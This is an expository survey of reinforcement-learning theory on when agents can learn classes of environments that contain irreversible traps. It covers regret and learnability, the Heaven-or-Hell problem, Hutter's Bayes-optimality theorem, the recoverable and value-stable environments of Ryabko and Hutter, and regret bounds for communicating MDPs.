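# When can an agent learn environments that contain irreversible traps?

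## What it means to learn a class of environments, and how a trap prevents it

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn how to act from the rewards their actions bring. The agent doesn't know its environment at first, so it has to experiment, and much of the theory concerns how much reward it loses while it learns. For many kinds of environment, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the agent gets more time. But most of these guarantees rely on assumptions that limit the harm a mistake can do. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) divides them into guarantees that assume the environment allows no fatal mistakes, and "episodic" guarantees, where the agent is periodically returned to its starting point or is scored as if past disasters did not count. Neither kind is much use to someone who wants to control a spacecraft or perform surgery (Kosoy's examples) and has no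 simulation accurate enough to practise in.

Without such an assumption, the agent cannot neglect an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, and cannot risk it, because it might lead to disaster (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*). Whether the agent can learn anyway depends on which environments it has to allow for and how they differ from one another.

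### Agents, environments and hypothesis classes

At each time step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1. The *history* is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses this setting. It is very broad, because what happens next may depend on the whole history and nothing resets the agent to an earlier situation.

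Some results assume a narrower setting, the finite Markov decision process (MDP). It has finitely many states, the agent sees which one it is in, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

The agent knows only that the true environment $\mu$ belongs to some set $\mathcal{M}$, the *hypothesis class*, which is finite or countable here.

### Regret and learnability

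Suppose the agent will act for $T$ steps. The number $T$ is the *horizon*. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in the environment $\mu$ is the expected reward it loses against the best policy for $\mu$, counted from the first step:

$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The comparison policy $\pi'$ knows $\mu$ in advance. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret lies between 0 and $T$, and average regret, $R_T/T$, between 0 and 1. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than $T$. For example, regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 after ten thousand steps and 1,000 after a million, so average regret falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If regret is linear, the agent keeps losing a fixed share of the available reward no matter how long it runs.

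A class $\mathcal{M}$ is *learnable* if there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, one for each horizon, such that

$$\frac{R_T(\pi_T,\mu)}{T} \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty, \text{ for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The same policies have to work in every member, since the agent cannot look up which member it is in.

Many papers replace the horizon with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent then lives forever, but a reward $n$ steps away counts only $\gamma^n$ as much as a reward now, and the total is

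$$U_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_{n+1}.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps this total between 0 and 1, so discounted regret (the best achievable expected $U_\gamma$ minus the policy's own) is already an average. A discount factor acts like a soft horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first hundred steps carry 63% of the weight. A class is then learnable if there is a policy $\pi_\gamma$ for each discount factor such that discounted regret goes to 0 in every member of the class as $\gamma \to 1$. A discounted regret of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ corresponds to a total regret of order $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps.

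The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy's maximum regret as its regret in the least favourable member of the class, and the minimax policy as the one with the smallest maximum regret. A finite class is learnable exactly when the minimax policy's average regret goes to zero. In an infinite class, the agent may learn different members at different speeds, and there may be no single rate that holds for all of them.

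Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. We can list the members as $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ and, for each $n$, take policies that learn the first $n$. From some horizon $T_n$ onwards, these policies have average regret below $1/n$ in all $n$ environments. We can choose the $T_n$ to be increasing and, for horizons between $T_n$ and $T_{n+1}$, use the policies built for the first $n$ members. Once $n \ge k$, these policies have average regret below $1/n$ in $\mu_k$, and this bound goes to zero as the horizon grows. It follows that if a countable class is not learnable, some finite subset of it is not learnable either.

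If a countable class is learnable, Bayes-optimal policies learn it, provided that the prior gives every environment $\mu$ in the class a positive weight $w(\mu)$. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes the prior-weighted average of expected reward across environments, so it minimizes the prior-weighted average of regret. That average regret goes to zero for any policies that learn the class, so it must also go to zero for the Bayes-optimal policies. Their regret in a single environment $\mu$ is at most the average divided by $w(\mu)$. Since $w(\mu)$ does not change with the horizon, their regret in each environment goes to zero too.

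### What makes an action a trap

Some mistakes cost a great deal and are over; others cost a little forever. To separate them, Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, looks at how the value of an action behaves as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Take a finite MDP in which the state $s$ yields reward $R(s)$. Let $V(s,\gamma)$ be the best discounted total obtainable from $s$, scaled by $1-\gamma$ as before. The value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards is

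$$Q(s,a,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',\gamma)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1 this is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, and it has an expansion in powers of $1-\gamma$:

$$Q(s,a,\gamma) = Q^0(s,a) + Q^1(s,a)\,(1-\gamma) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q^2(s,a)\,(1-\gamma)^2 + \dots$$

The leading term $Q^0(s,a)$ is the best long-run average reward the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Temporary losses appear only in the later terms, which vanish as the agent becomes infinitely patient ($\gamma \to 1$).

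An action $a$ is *safe* in state $s$ if it maximizes $Q^0(s,\cdot)$. Otherwise it is a *trap*, and taking it loses a share $\Delta = \max_b Q^0(s,b) - Q^0(s,a)$ of the long-run value.

Here is a constructed example. A machine earns reward 1 per step while it runs. Besides leaving it alone, the operator has two other actions. Forcing the machine jams it for ten steps, at reward 0, after which it runs as before. Overheating it does slight permanent damage, so that it earns 0.9 per step from then on, whatever the operator does. Leaving it alone has value 1. The other values are

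$$Q(\text{force}) = (1-\gamma) + \gamma^{11} = 1 - 10(1-\gamma) + 55(1-\gamma)^2 - \dots$$

$$Q(\text{overheat}) = (1-\gamma) + 0.9\gamma = 0.9 + 0.1(1-\gamma).$$

| Discount factor | Value lost by forcing once | Value lost by overheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.586 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

An operator who looks only ten steps ahead should worry more about the jam, which causes more than six times the loss that overheating does. At a hundred steps the two losses are about equal, and at a thousand the loss from the jam is trivial. Forcing has leading term 1 and is safe. Overheating has leading term 0.9 and is a trap with $\Delta = 0.1$. "Safe" is a technical term here, and some safe actions still cause large losses. The table also shows that safe actions and traps are sharply separated only in the limit. At any fixed discount factor, being a trap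 is a matter of degree.

An action can be a trap even if it is unlikely to cause permanent harm. For example, an action that has a 1% probability of stopping the machine for good and is otherwise harmless has a leading term of 0.99, which makes it a trap. But if every available action leads to permanent ruin, all the leading terms are equal and every action is safe. The best action is always safe, so there is always at least one safe action.

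Regret is the discounted sum of the value lost at each step. Writing $s_n$ and $a_n$ for the state and action after $n$ steps, with $s_0$ the starting state,

$$\text{discounted regret} = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_n,\gamma) - Q(s_n,a_n,\gamma)\big],$$

because $V(s_n,\gamma)$ at one step cancels against the expected future value counted at the step before. If the policy takes a trap of size $\Delta$ with probability $p$ at some fixed step, that one step adds about $p\Delta$ to the regret, however patient the agent. A safe mistake adds only some multiple of $1-\gamma$.

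Avoiding traps is not enough for an agent to learn. An operator who forces the machine every time it comes free never takes a trap, but earns only one unit every eleven steps and has linear regret. Kosoy makes the same point in the 2019 paper with the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Every arm is safe, but pulling arms at random still loses a fixed share of the reward unless they all pay the same. To learn, an agent also has to stop making recoverable mistakes. That generally requires exploration, which can lead the agent into a trap.

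### The Heaven-or-Hell problem

The smallest class that no agent can learn has two environments, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. In both, the agent faces two buttons, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its first press determines the reward on every step from then on. In $\mu_1$, pressing $\alpha$ first brings reward 0 and pressing $\beta$ first brings reward 1. In $\mu_2$, the rewards are swapped.

Let $\pi$ be any policy, and let $p$ be the probability that it presses $\alpha$ first. The best policy for either environment earns $T$, so

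$$R_T(\pi,\mu_1) = pT, \qquad R_T(\pi,\mu_2) = (1-p)T.$$

The two regrets add up to $T$ whatever $p$ is, so the larger is at least $T/2$. No policy has worst-case average regret below 1/2, and choosing the first button by a fair coin flip achieves exactly 1/2. With discounting, the regrets are $p$ and $1-p$ for every $\gamma$, so raising $\gamma$ does not help. The agent can't tell $\mu_1$ from $\mu_2$ until after the first press, when its choices no longer matter. A third button that let the agent wait at reward 0 would only waste time, since waiting looks the same in both environments.

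Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, reach the same bound by averaging over the two environments. If each button is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm has expected regret below $T/2$, even if it knows everything else about the problem. An algorithm's worst-case regret is at least its average regret, so the worst-case bound follows.

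A trap can make a class unlearnable without causing a total loss. Suppose that on the first step some action is a trap of size $\Delta$ in one environment, while in another environment all the other actions are traps of size $\Delta$. In the limit, a policy that takes the action with probability $p$ has average regret of at least $p\Delta$ in the first environment and $(1-p)\Delta$ in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least $\Delta/2$. With the machine's permanent loss of a tenth, this lower bound would be 0.05. That is a much smaller loss, but it never goes away, so the class is still unlearnable.

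According to *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a trap prevents learning when the same action is necessary for near-maximal reward in another environment of the class and the agent can observe nothing beforehand that distinguishes the two environments. A class may still be learnable if its environments allow recovery from every mistake, if the risky action is never necessary for near-maximal reward, or if the agent gets some evidence before choosing, such as an experiment or advice from someone who knows.

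### Learnability belongs to the class

The class whose only member is $\mu_1$ is learnable, by the policy that presses $\beta$. More generally, any class $\{\mu\}$ with a single member is learnable. Let $\pi_T$ be a best policy for $\mu$ over $T$ steps. Its regret is zero at every horizon. This holds for any $\mu$, even one with many traps and only one safe path, because $\pi_T$ follows that path.

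So learnability is a property of a class of environments, not of a single environment. The classes $\{\mu_1\}$ and $\{\mu_2\}$ are each learnable, but their union is not. The agent has trouble in the Heaven-or-Hell problem because its hypotheses differ on which button is the trap.

Even the number of traps depends on how one divides uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose a single environment $\nu$ contains a hidden fair coin that decides at the start which button is good. Each button then has expected value 1/2, and no policy can do better on average, so pressing either button has zero regret and neither is a trap. Yet an agent that gives $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ equal prior probability expects exactly the same histories as an agent that is certain of $\nu$. The problem is trivially learnable if the uncertainty is inside the environment, but unlearnable if it is between two hypotheses. The agent's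 prospects are the same in both cases, but the policy it is compared with is different. The best policy in $\nu$ can't depend on the hidden coin, whereas the best policy in each of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ presses the good button.

### One policy for all time, or one for each horizon

The definition of learnability lets the agent use a different policy for each horizon. Leike and colleagues instead require a single fixed policy whose regret is sublinear as $T$ grows. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the difference matters even for a class of one environment, which is always learnable, because it may be impossible for any fixed policy to achieve sublinear regret in that environment.

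In one constructed example, the agent has a "wait" action, with reward 0, and a "stop" action that it can use only once. Stopping at step $t$ brings reward 1 on each of the next $t$ steps and 0 forever after. Over an even horizon $T$, the best plan is to stop at $T/2$, which earns $T/2$, so an agent that knows $T$ has no regret. But a fixed policy, which does not depend on $T$, must stop at some particular step or never. If it stops at step 1,000, it earns 1,000, a share of $T/2$ that tends to 0 as the horizon grows. Even if the policy randomises its stopping time, its average regret tends to 1/2.

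Each finite MDP has one policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, so a fixed policy is enough when the agent already knows the MDP. The difference between a fixed policy and one chosen for the horizon matters again when the agent has to explore among traps. If a fixed policy ever enters a trap of size $\Delta$ with positive probability $p$, its expected loss at every later horizon $T$ is about $p\Delta T$, which is linear in $T$. A policy chosen for the horizon can take less risk when the horizon is longer. If it accepts a probability of $1/\sqrt{T}$ of falling into a trap, the risk is 1% over ten thousand steps and 0.1% over a million, and the expected loss from the trap is at most $\sqrt{T}$.

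This requires the agent to know roughly how long it will act. Plaut and colleagues assume that $T$ is known in advance. The parameters of Kosoy's 2019 algorithm depend on the discount factor, so the paper describes it as not "anytime", meaning that it needs information about when it will stop. Where mistakes are recoverable, a standard remedy is the doubling trick, which runs the algorithm for a short horizon, then for one twice as long, and so on. But when there are traps, each new run starts in whatever situation the last one left, and later runs can't make up for the small risks taken in early ones.

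### Three yardsticks

Not every result in this literature concerns regret, and the alternatives come apart exactly where traps are involved.

*Regret from the start* compares a policy with the best informed policy from the first step. To do well, a policy must avoid permanent losses, or risk them only with vanishing probability, and must stop incurring temporary ones.

*The best long-run average* requires one fixed policy whose average reward converges to the highest possible average in each environment of the class. A finite loss doesn't affect the long-run average, but a permanent one lowers it by the full amount. Such a policy is called *self-optimizing*. Ryabko and Hutter's *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) uses this standard and, much like Kosoy's expansion, distinguishes irreversible actions, or "traps", from actions that cause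 only a temporary loss.

*Optimality from the present situation*, usually called *asymptotic optimality*, requires a policy's expected future reward to approach the best still available after the history the policy has produced. Leike and colleagues define it by the condition $V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0$, where $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, $V^\pi_\mu$ is the discounted value of continuing with $\pi$, and $V^*_\mu$ is the discounted value of continuing optimally. An agent that has pressed the wrong button satisfies this condition because every action now has the same value, even though its average regret is 1.

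## Classes that allow recovery from mistakes, 2002 to 2008

In 2002, Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proved that if a countable class of environments is learnable, meaning that policies with vanishing average regret exist for it, then the Bayes-optimal policies have vanishing average regret too. Hutter assumed learnability because some classes admit no policy that does well in every member. This left open which classes are learnable. The first answers were classes in which an agent can recover from its mistakes.

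### Hutter's theorem and its proof

For each horizon $T$, let $\pi^w_T$ be the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior that gives each environment $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu) > 0$, where the weights sum to 1. Let $\tilde\pi_T$ be any policies whose average regret goes to zero in every environment in the class.

Hutter's proof is the argument already sketched for learnable classes. Regret is never negative, and no policy has a smaller prior-weighted regret than $\pi^w_T$, so for any environment $\mu$ in the class,

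$$w(\mu)\,R_T(\pi^w_T,\mu) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,R_T(\pi^w_T,\nu) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,R_T(\tilde\pi_T,\nu).$$

Dividing by $w(\mu)T$ gives

$$\frac{R_T(\pi^w_T,\mu)}{T} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)} \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\frac{R_T(\tilde\pi_T,\nu)}{T}.$$

It remains to show that the sum on the right goes to zero. In a finite class it does, because each term does. In an infinite class, some environments may take far longer to learn than others. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, however, we can pick finitely many environments that carry all but $\varepsilon$ of the prior weight. Average regret never exceeds 1, so the remaining environments contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the sum. For a long enough horizon, average regret is below $\varepsilon$ in each of the chosen environments, so together they also contribute at most $\varepsilon$. The sum is then at most $2\varepsilon$, and since $\varepsilon$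 was arbitrary, it goes to zero.

The factor $1/w(\mu)$ can be large. If some policy loses at most 100 units of reward in every member of the class, the bound for the Bayes-optimal policy is 1,000 units in an environment with prior weight 0.1, and 100,000 in one with weight 0.001. For very broad classes, Hutter favours a prior weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. An environment whose shortest program is 30 bits long then has a factor of about a billion. The factor doesn't grow with the horizon, so it affects how long learning takes but not whether it succeeds.

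However, the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments. That class contains both environments of the Heaven-or-Hell problem, so no policies have vanishing average regret on it. Hutter also proved, without any assumption about the class, that a Bayes-optimal policy is always *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. In the Heaven-or-Hell problem, the two regrets always add up to $T$, so a policy can only improve in one environment by getting worse in the other. Every policy is therefore Pareto-optimal there, and Pareto-optimality does not distinguish a Bayes-optimal policy from any other.

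### The horizon in Hutter's result

Hutter's policy $\pi^w_T$ depends on the horizon. It maximizes reward over exactly $T$ steps, so another value of $T$ may require another policy. Hutter calls this the theorem's "unattractive point". An obvious repair is to have the agent plan ahead to a later step as time passes, for example to step $k^2$ when it is at step $k$, but Hutter warns that this can perform very badly. The paper uses the word "self-optimizing" for sequences of policies with one for each horizon, but the theorem concerns learnability and doesn't supply a single policy for all time.

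A second theorem in the paper needs only one fixed Bayes-optimal policy. It replaces the horizon with a discount that flattens out over time, such as a weight of $1/k^2$ on the reward at step $k$. At step $k$, about half of the remaining weight lies within the next $k$ steps, so the agent looks further ahead as time passes. With probability one, the policy's expected future reward approaches the best available, provided that some sequence of policies achieves this in every member of the class. The proof is the same except that it uses the agent's current belief in $\mu$ instead of the prior weight $w(\mu)$, so Hutter also has to show that belief in the true environment does not converge to zero. When $\mu$ is true, the expected value of the prior weight divided by the current belief never increases, so this ratio converges to a finite value by a standard convergence theorem.

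Hutter removes the horizon by instead judging the agent on whether it acts optimally from its present situation onward. An agent can meet this standard even after a mistake it cannot undo.

### A class that Hutter's theorem covers

The first theorem applies only to classes for which good policies exist. Hutter's example is the class of finite MDPs in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. The paper calls these MDPs *ergodic*, but regret theory calls them *communicating* and uses "ergodic" for the stronger condition that every policy keeps returning to every state. This section uses "communicating" because a bad policy may leave the agent stuck in such an MDP, though the agent can always switch to a policy that gets it out.

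Hutter's crude policy for this class acts at random for about $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ steps, or about 10,000 steps out of a million. It then estimates the transition probabilities and follows the policy that is optimal for those estimates. The random phase loses at most $T^{2/3}$ in reward. The estimates are off by about one over the square root of the number of random steps, or $T^{-1/3}$, which reduces the reward on each later step by a similar amount. Total regret is therefore of order $T^{2/3}$, and average regret is of order $T^{-1/3}$.

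The hidden constant can be huge because exploring at random is slow. For an MDP with ten states, two actions and deterministic moves, Hutter's argument guarantees only that the agent reaches any given state within nine steps with probability at least $1/512$. This doesn't affect the theorem, which only needs some policy with vanishing average regret to exist. The Bayes-optimal agent never has to explore this way, and its average regret then also vanishes, at order $T^{-1/3}$ or better if the class is finite.

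It matters that ten thousand random steps do no lasting harm. If the environment allowed even one irreversible mistake, an agent that acted randomly for longer and longer periods would almost certainly make it.

### Recoverable environments

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, looked for much broader classes that still have a self-optimizing policy, now in the strict sense of one fixed policy. They pointed out that an agent only has to get back to an earlier level of reward, not an earlier state, a requirement that makes sense even if the environment has no identifiable states. The expanded 2008 version, *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, treats whether the agent can recover and how fast it can do so as separate questions.

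$G_\nu$ is the best long-run average reward in the environment $\nu$. The paper assumes that some policy reaches $G_\nu$ with probability one and that no policy exceeds it. The weaker of the paper's two conditions uses only the *upper* average, the highest level that the average reward keeps coming back to. If a policy's average swings forever between 0.2 and 0.9, its upper average is 0.9.

An environment is *recoverable* if, after every finite history that can occur in it, some policy still reaches the best upper average with probability one. Neither Heaven-or-Hell environment is recoverable, because after the wrong press the best available average is 0 instead of 1.

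For any countable class of recoverable environments, a single policy reaches the best upper average in every member (Theorem 4 of the 2008 paper). The policy goes through the environments in an order in which each comes up infinitely often. When $\nu$ comes up, the agent follows the optimal policy for $\nu$ until either its average reward gets within a small tolerance of the best average for $\nu$ or the evidence against $\nu$ passes a threshold. Then it moves on to the next environment with a smaller tolerance and a stricter threshold. Each time the true environment comes up, the agent's average gets close to the best average again, because recoverability ensures that the best average is still attainable after the earlier wrong guesses.

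The average may collapse between these moments, because nothing limits how much the agent loses while it follows policies meant for other environments. A guarantee about the upper average permits such collapses. To keep the average high permanently, the agent must also be able to recover quickly.

### Value-stable environments

Ryabko and Hutter explain the stronger condition by comparing two people. Person A has taken $k$ steps, possibly all bad, and then learns the true environment and how to act in it. Person B has acted optimally from the start. The environment is *value-stable* if, from step $k$ onwards, A falls behind B by only $o(k)$, an amount that becomes negligible relative to $k$ as $k$ grows.

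Formally, there must be a sequence of benchmark rewards $b_1, b_2, \dots$ (B's expected rewards) whose average converges to $G_\nu$. After every history $h_k$ of the steps before $k$, there must be a policy whose rewards $r_i$ satisfy

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} b_i - \sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r_i \;>\; d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon \;\Big|\; h_k\Big) \;\le\; \varphi(n,\varepsilon)$$

for all $n$ and all $\varepsilon > 0$. Here $d(k,\varepsilon)/k$ must go to zero as $k$ grows, and for each $\varepsilon$ the sum $\varphi(1,\varepsilon) + \varphi(2,\varepsilon) + \dots$ must be finite. The function $d$ is the cost of recovery. The term $n\varepsilon$ and the probability $\varphi$ allow for bad luck, and neither may depend on what happened before step $k$.

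If $d(k) = \sqrt{k}$, an agent loses up to 10 units of reward when recovering from a hundred bad steps, and up to 1,000 when recovering from a million, which is a thousandth of the number of bad steps. If $d(k) = k$, it can lose another million units when recovering from a million bad steps. In the machine example, forcing the machine jams it for ten steps whatever happened earlier, so a machine with no other hazard is value-stable with $d = 10$. A machine that can overheat is not even recoverable.

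Every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. This was the main theorem in 2006 and is Theorem 3 of the 2008 paper. It gives no rate of convergence.

### How the policy works

The construction is easiest to follow when all the environments are deterministic, so that a single wrong prediction rules one out. The agent keeps a list of the environments and works with two at a time. Its current hypothesis is the first environment on the list that is consistent with the history, and the rival is the first consistent environment whose best average is higher.

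The agent starts by exploiting its current hypothesis, following the optimal policy for the environment it describes until its average reward is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best average possible there. If the agent cannot get that close, the hypothesis was wrong and the agent takes the next consistent one.

Once the average is close enough, the agent tests the rival by doing what would be optimal if the rival were true. If the rewards fall short of what the rival predicts, the agent discards it and picks another. Otherwise, the agent goes back to exploiting the current hypothesis, then tests the same rival again with a smaller $\varepsilon$. This cycle can't go on forever. If the current hypothesis is true, no policy can keep earning more than the best average possible under it, so the rival must eventually fail. If the rival keeps succeeding, the current hypothesis is false and the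 history will be inconsistent with it.

Each round therefore eliminates one of the two environments in finite time. Only finitely many environments come before the true one on the list, so the true one (or one that the agent can't distinguish from it based on the history) eventually becomes the current hypothesis and remains so. The agent never stops testing other environments, since an infinite list may always contain another with a higher best average, but the fraction of time it spends on tests approaches zero.

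Fast recovery limits how much reward the agent loses in each test. If the agent starts a test at step $k$, its first rewards may be poor even if the rival hypothesis is true, because it has spent $k$ steps pursuing something else and has to recover. It can't fairly reject the rival until it has allowed for a loss of $d(k)$. With $d(k) = \sqrt{k}$, a test that starts at step one million requires an allowance of about 1,000 units. With $d(k) = k$, it requires a million, and a failed test could halve the agent's average reward. Repeated tests of this kind would keep pulling the average down, however rarely the agent ran them. The agent also loses reward when it returns to its current hypothesis after a test, and value-stability limits that loss in the same way.

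When environments are random, no finite history strictly rules one out. Ryabko and Hutter therefore divide the probability that an environment $\nu$ gives to the history by the probability under the prior-weighted mixture of all environments. For the true environment, this ratio stays above some positive level with probability one. For an environment whose long-run behaviour is incompatible with what the agent sees, it tends to zero. The agent sets aside environments whose ratio is below a threshold, and lowers the threshold whenever it has to abandon its current hypothesis. An unlucky run may make it set aside the true environment for a while, but not permanently.

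A self-optimizing policy need not have sublinear regret. In a variant of the Heaven-or-Hell problem, the agent can wait at reward 0 for any number of steps and can press only one button, once. In $\mu_1$, pressing $\alpha$ at step $t$ gives reward 1 on each of the next $t$ steps and 0 afterwards, while pressing $\beta$ gives no reward. In $\mu_2$ the buttons are swapped. Every policy has a long-run average of 0 in both environments, so both are value-stable and every policy is self-optimizing. But over an even horizon $T$, an agent that knows the environment presses the correct button at step $T/2$ and earns $T/2$. An agent that doesn't know it earns at most half of that in one of the two environments, so its average regret there is at least 1/4. This happens because the best average over $T$ steps stays at 1/2 while the best long-run average $G_\nu$ is 0. In finite MDPs the best average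 over $T$ steps converges to the best long-run average, and a self-optimizing policy does have sublinear regret.

### Three examples

The mildest case is *sequence prediction*, in which the agent guesses the next observation and its guesses have no effect on what comes next. A wrong guess therefore loses at most one unit of reward, so $d = 1$. Such environments also show why Theorem 3 requires a countable class. The class of all deterministic sequences is uncountable, and for every deterministic policy it contains a sequence on which the policy is wrong at every step. No policy is self-optimizing for that class, even though none of its environments contains a trap.

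Every finite communicating MDP is also value-stable. From any state, the agent can return to the states that an optimal policy visits, in a finite expected time that doesn't depend on how it reached its current state. The 2008 paper extends the result to some partially observable MDPs, where the agent doesn't see the state directly, and to environments where the influence of the past fades quickly enough.

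The third example is a bandit with infinitely many arms, numbered from 0. Arm $i$ gives a reward of 1 with probability $\delta_i$ and otherwise 0. The agent starts at arm 0 and has three actions: pull the current arm, move up one arm, or move down. Moving gives no reward. Whether this environment is value-stable depends on how fast the agent can move down.

If the action "down" returns the agent directly to arm 0, the environment is value-stable. There may be no best arm, because the $\delta_i$ may approach a limit that none of them reaches. An optimal policy then has to keep moving to better arms, but it can move slowly enough to be no higher than arm $\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$. An agent that has made mistakes during the first $k$ steps can return to arm 0 in one move and then climb at most about $\sqrt{k}$ arms to catch up.

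If "down" moves the agent by only one arm, the environment is still recoverable but may not be value-stable. Suppose arm 0 always gives a reward of 1 and every other arm gives 0. An agent that has climbed for 1,000 steps needs another 1,000 to get back, so $d(k)$ is about $k$. Its average reward is 0 after 2,000 steps, 0.9 after 20,000 and 0.99 after 200,000. A single excursion does not lower the long-run average, but an agent that keeps making longer ones will repeatedly bring its average back down.

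### Value-stability is sufficient but not necessary

A class can have a self-optimizing policy without being value-stable. The environment $\mu_1$ is not even recoverable, yet always pressing $\beta$ is self-optimizing for the class that contains only $\mu_1$. Claim 13 of the 2008 paper gives an infinite class with the same property, in which recovering from mistakes takes about as long as making them. Adding one more environment to that class leaves it without a self-optimizing policy. The same example shows that Theorem 3 fails if $d(k)$ may be as large as $k$.

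The slow version of the bandit is a constructed example of a class that an agent can learn without value-stability. In every environment of the class, arm 0 always gives reward 1/2. In $\nu_j$, arm $j$ always gives reward 1 and all the other arms above 0 give reward 0. In one further environment, all the arms above 0 give reward 0. "Down" moves the agent by only one arm, so none of these environments is value-stable. But the agent can stay at arm 0 and, at step $j^3$, climb to arm $j$, try it once, and come back if the reward is 0. This takes $2j+1$ steps. By step one million, the agent has tested a hundred arms in about 10,200 steps, roughly 1% of its time, and the share keeps falling. If some arm gives reward 1, the agent finds it and stays there, so this policy is self-optimizing for the whole class.

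Value-stability requires fast recovery from every history, including those a sensible agent would never produce. The agent in this example never climbs a thousand arms until it has a long record of reward, so it doesn't matter that climbing that far at the start would lose a lot of reward.

### Environments that do not allow recovery

The 2008 paper also covers what an agent can achieve when mistakes are permanent. Let $G_\nu(h)$ be the best long-run average still available in $\nu$ after the history $h$. The *worst-case value* $W_\nu$ is the infimum of $G_\nu(h)$ over all histories that can occur, so the agent can still secure at least this average after any finite sequence of actions, however bad. An environment is *worst-case value-stable* if it satisfies the definition of value-stability with $W_\nu$ in place of $G_\nu$.

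According to Theorem 6, for every countable class of such environments there is a single policy whose long-run average is, with probability one, at least $W_\nu$ in each environment $\nu$ in the class. The theorem's second part gives the same guarantee for the upper average and requires only that the best upper average is well defined after every history.

This guarantee is useful when the worst trap is mild. For the machine that can overheat, $W_\nu$ is 0.9, so the operator loses at most a tenth of the reward in the long run. But in the Heaven-or-Hell problem, $W_\nu$ is 0 in both environments, so every policy meets the guarantee, including the one that presses the wrong button. In general, one reachable disaster lowers $W_\nu$ to the level of that disaster, even if it is easy to avoid. For example, if a car can drive off a cliff at any moment, the theorem guarantees no more than the average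 reward of a wrecked car.

The policy behind Theorem 6 may do better than this. It works like the one for Theorem 3, except that it aims for the best average still available after the current history and revises that target at every step. But it tests a rival hypothesis by doing what would be best if the rival were true, so the agent takes the trap when it tests a rival under which the trap is the best action.

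### Regret theory still assumes that the agent can get back

Work on regret in finite MDPs has become far more precise since 2008, but its standard assumption is still a form of recoverability. An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Equivalently, its *diameter*

$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s']$$

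is finite. A *weakly communicating* MDP may also have some states that the agent passes through at most for a while under any policy. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, state openly that without resets, sublinear regret requires some structural assumption of this kind.

The bounds depend on the diameter $D$ because it limits how much reward a mistake can lose. An agent that ends up in the wrong state can return in about $D$ steps, so it loses at most about $D$ units of reward. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the early algorithm UCRL2 has regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can have worst-case regret below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$. Later bounds replace $D$ with the largest difference in total reward between starting in one state and starting in another, which is never larger than $D$.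 Both quantities are infinite in the Heaven-or-Hell problem, so the bounds guarantee nothing there.

Two papers from 2025 settled how fast regret must grow in a given communicating MDP. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, proved that any consistent learner (one whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$ in all the MDPs under consideration) has regret of at least

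$$K(M)\log T + o(\log T)$$

in the MDP $M$. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gave an algorithm that matches this bound, including the constant. Regret that grows like $\log T$ only doubles between a million steps and a million million.

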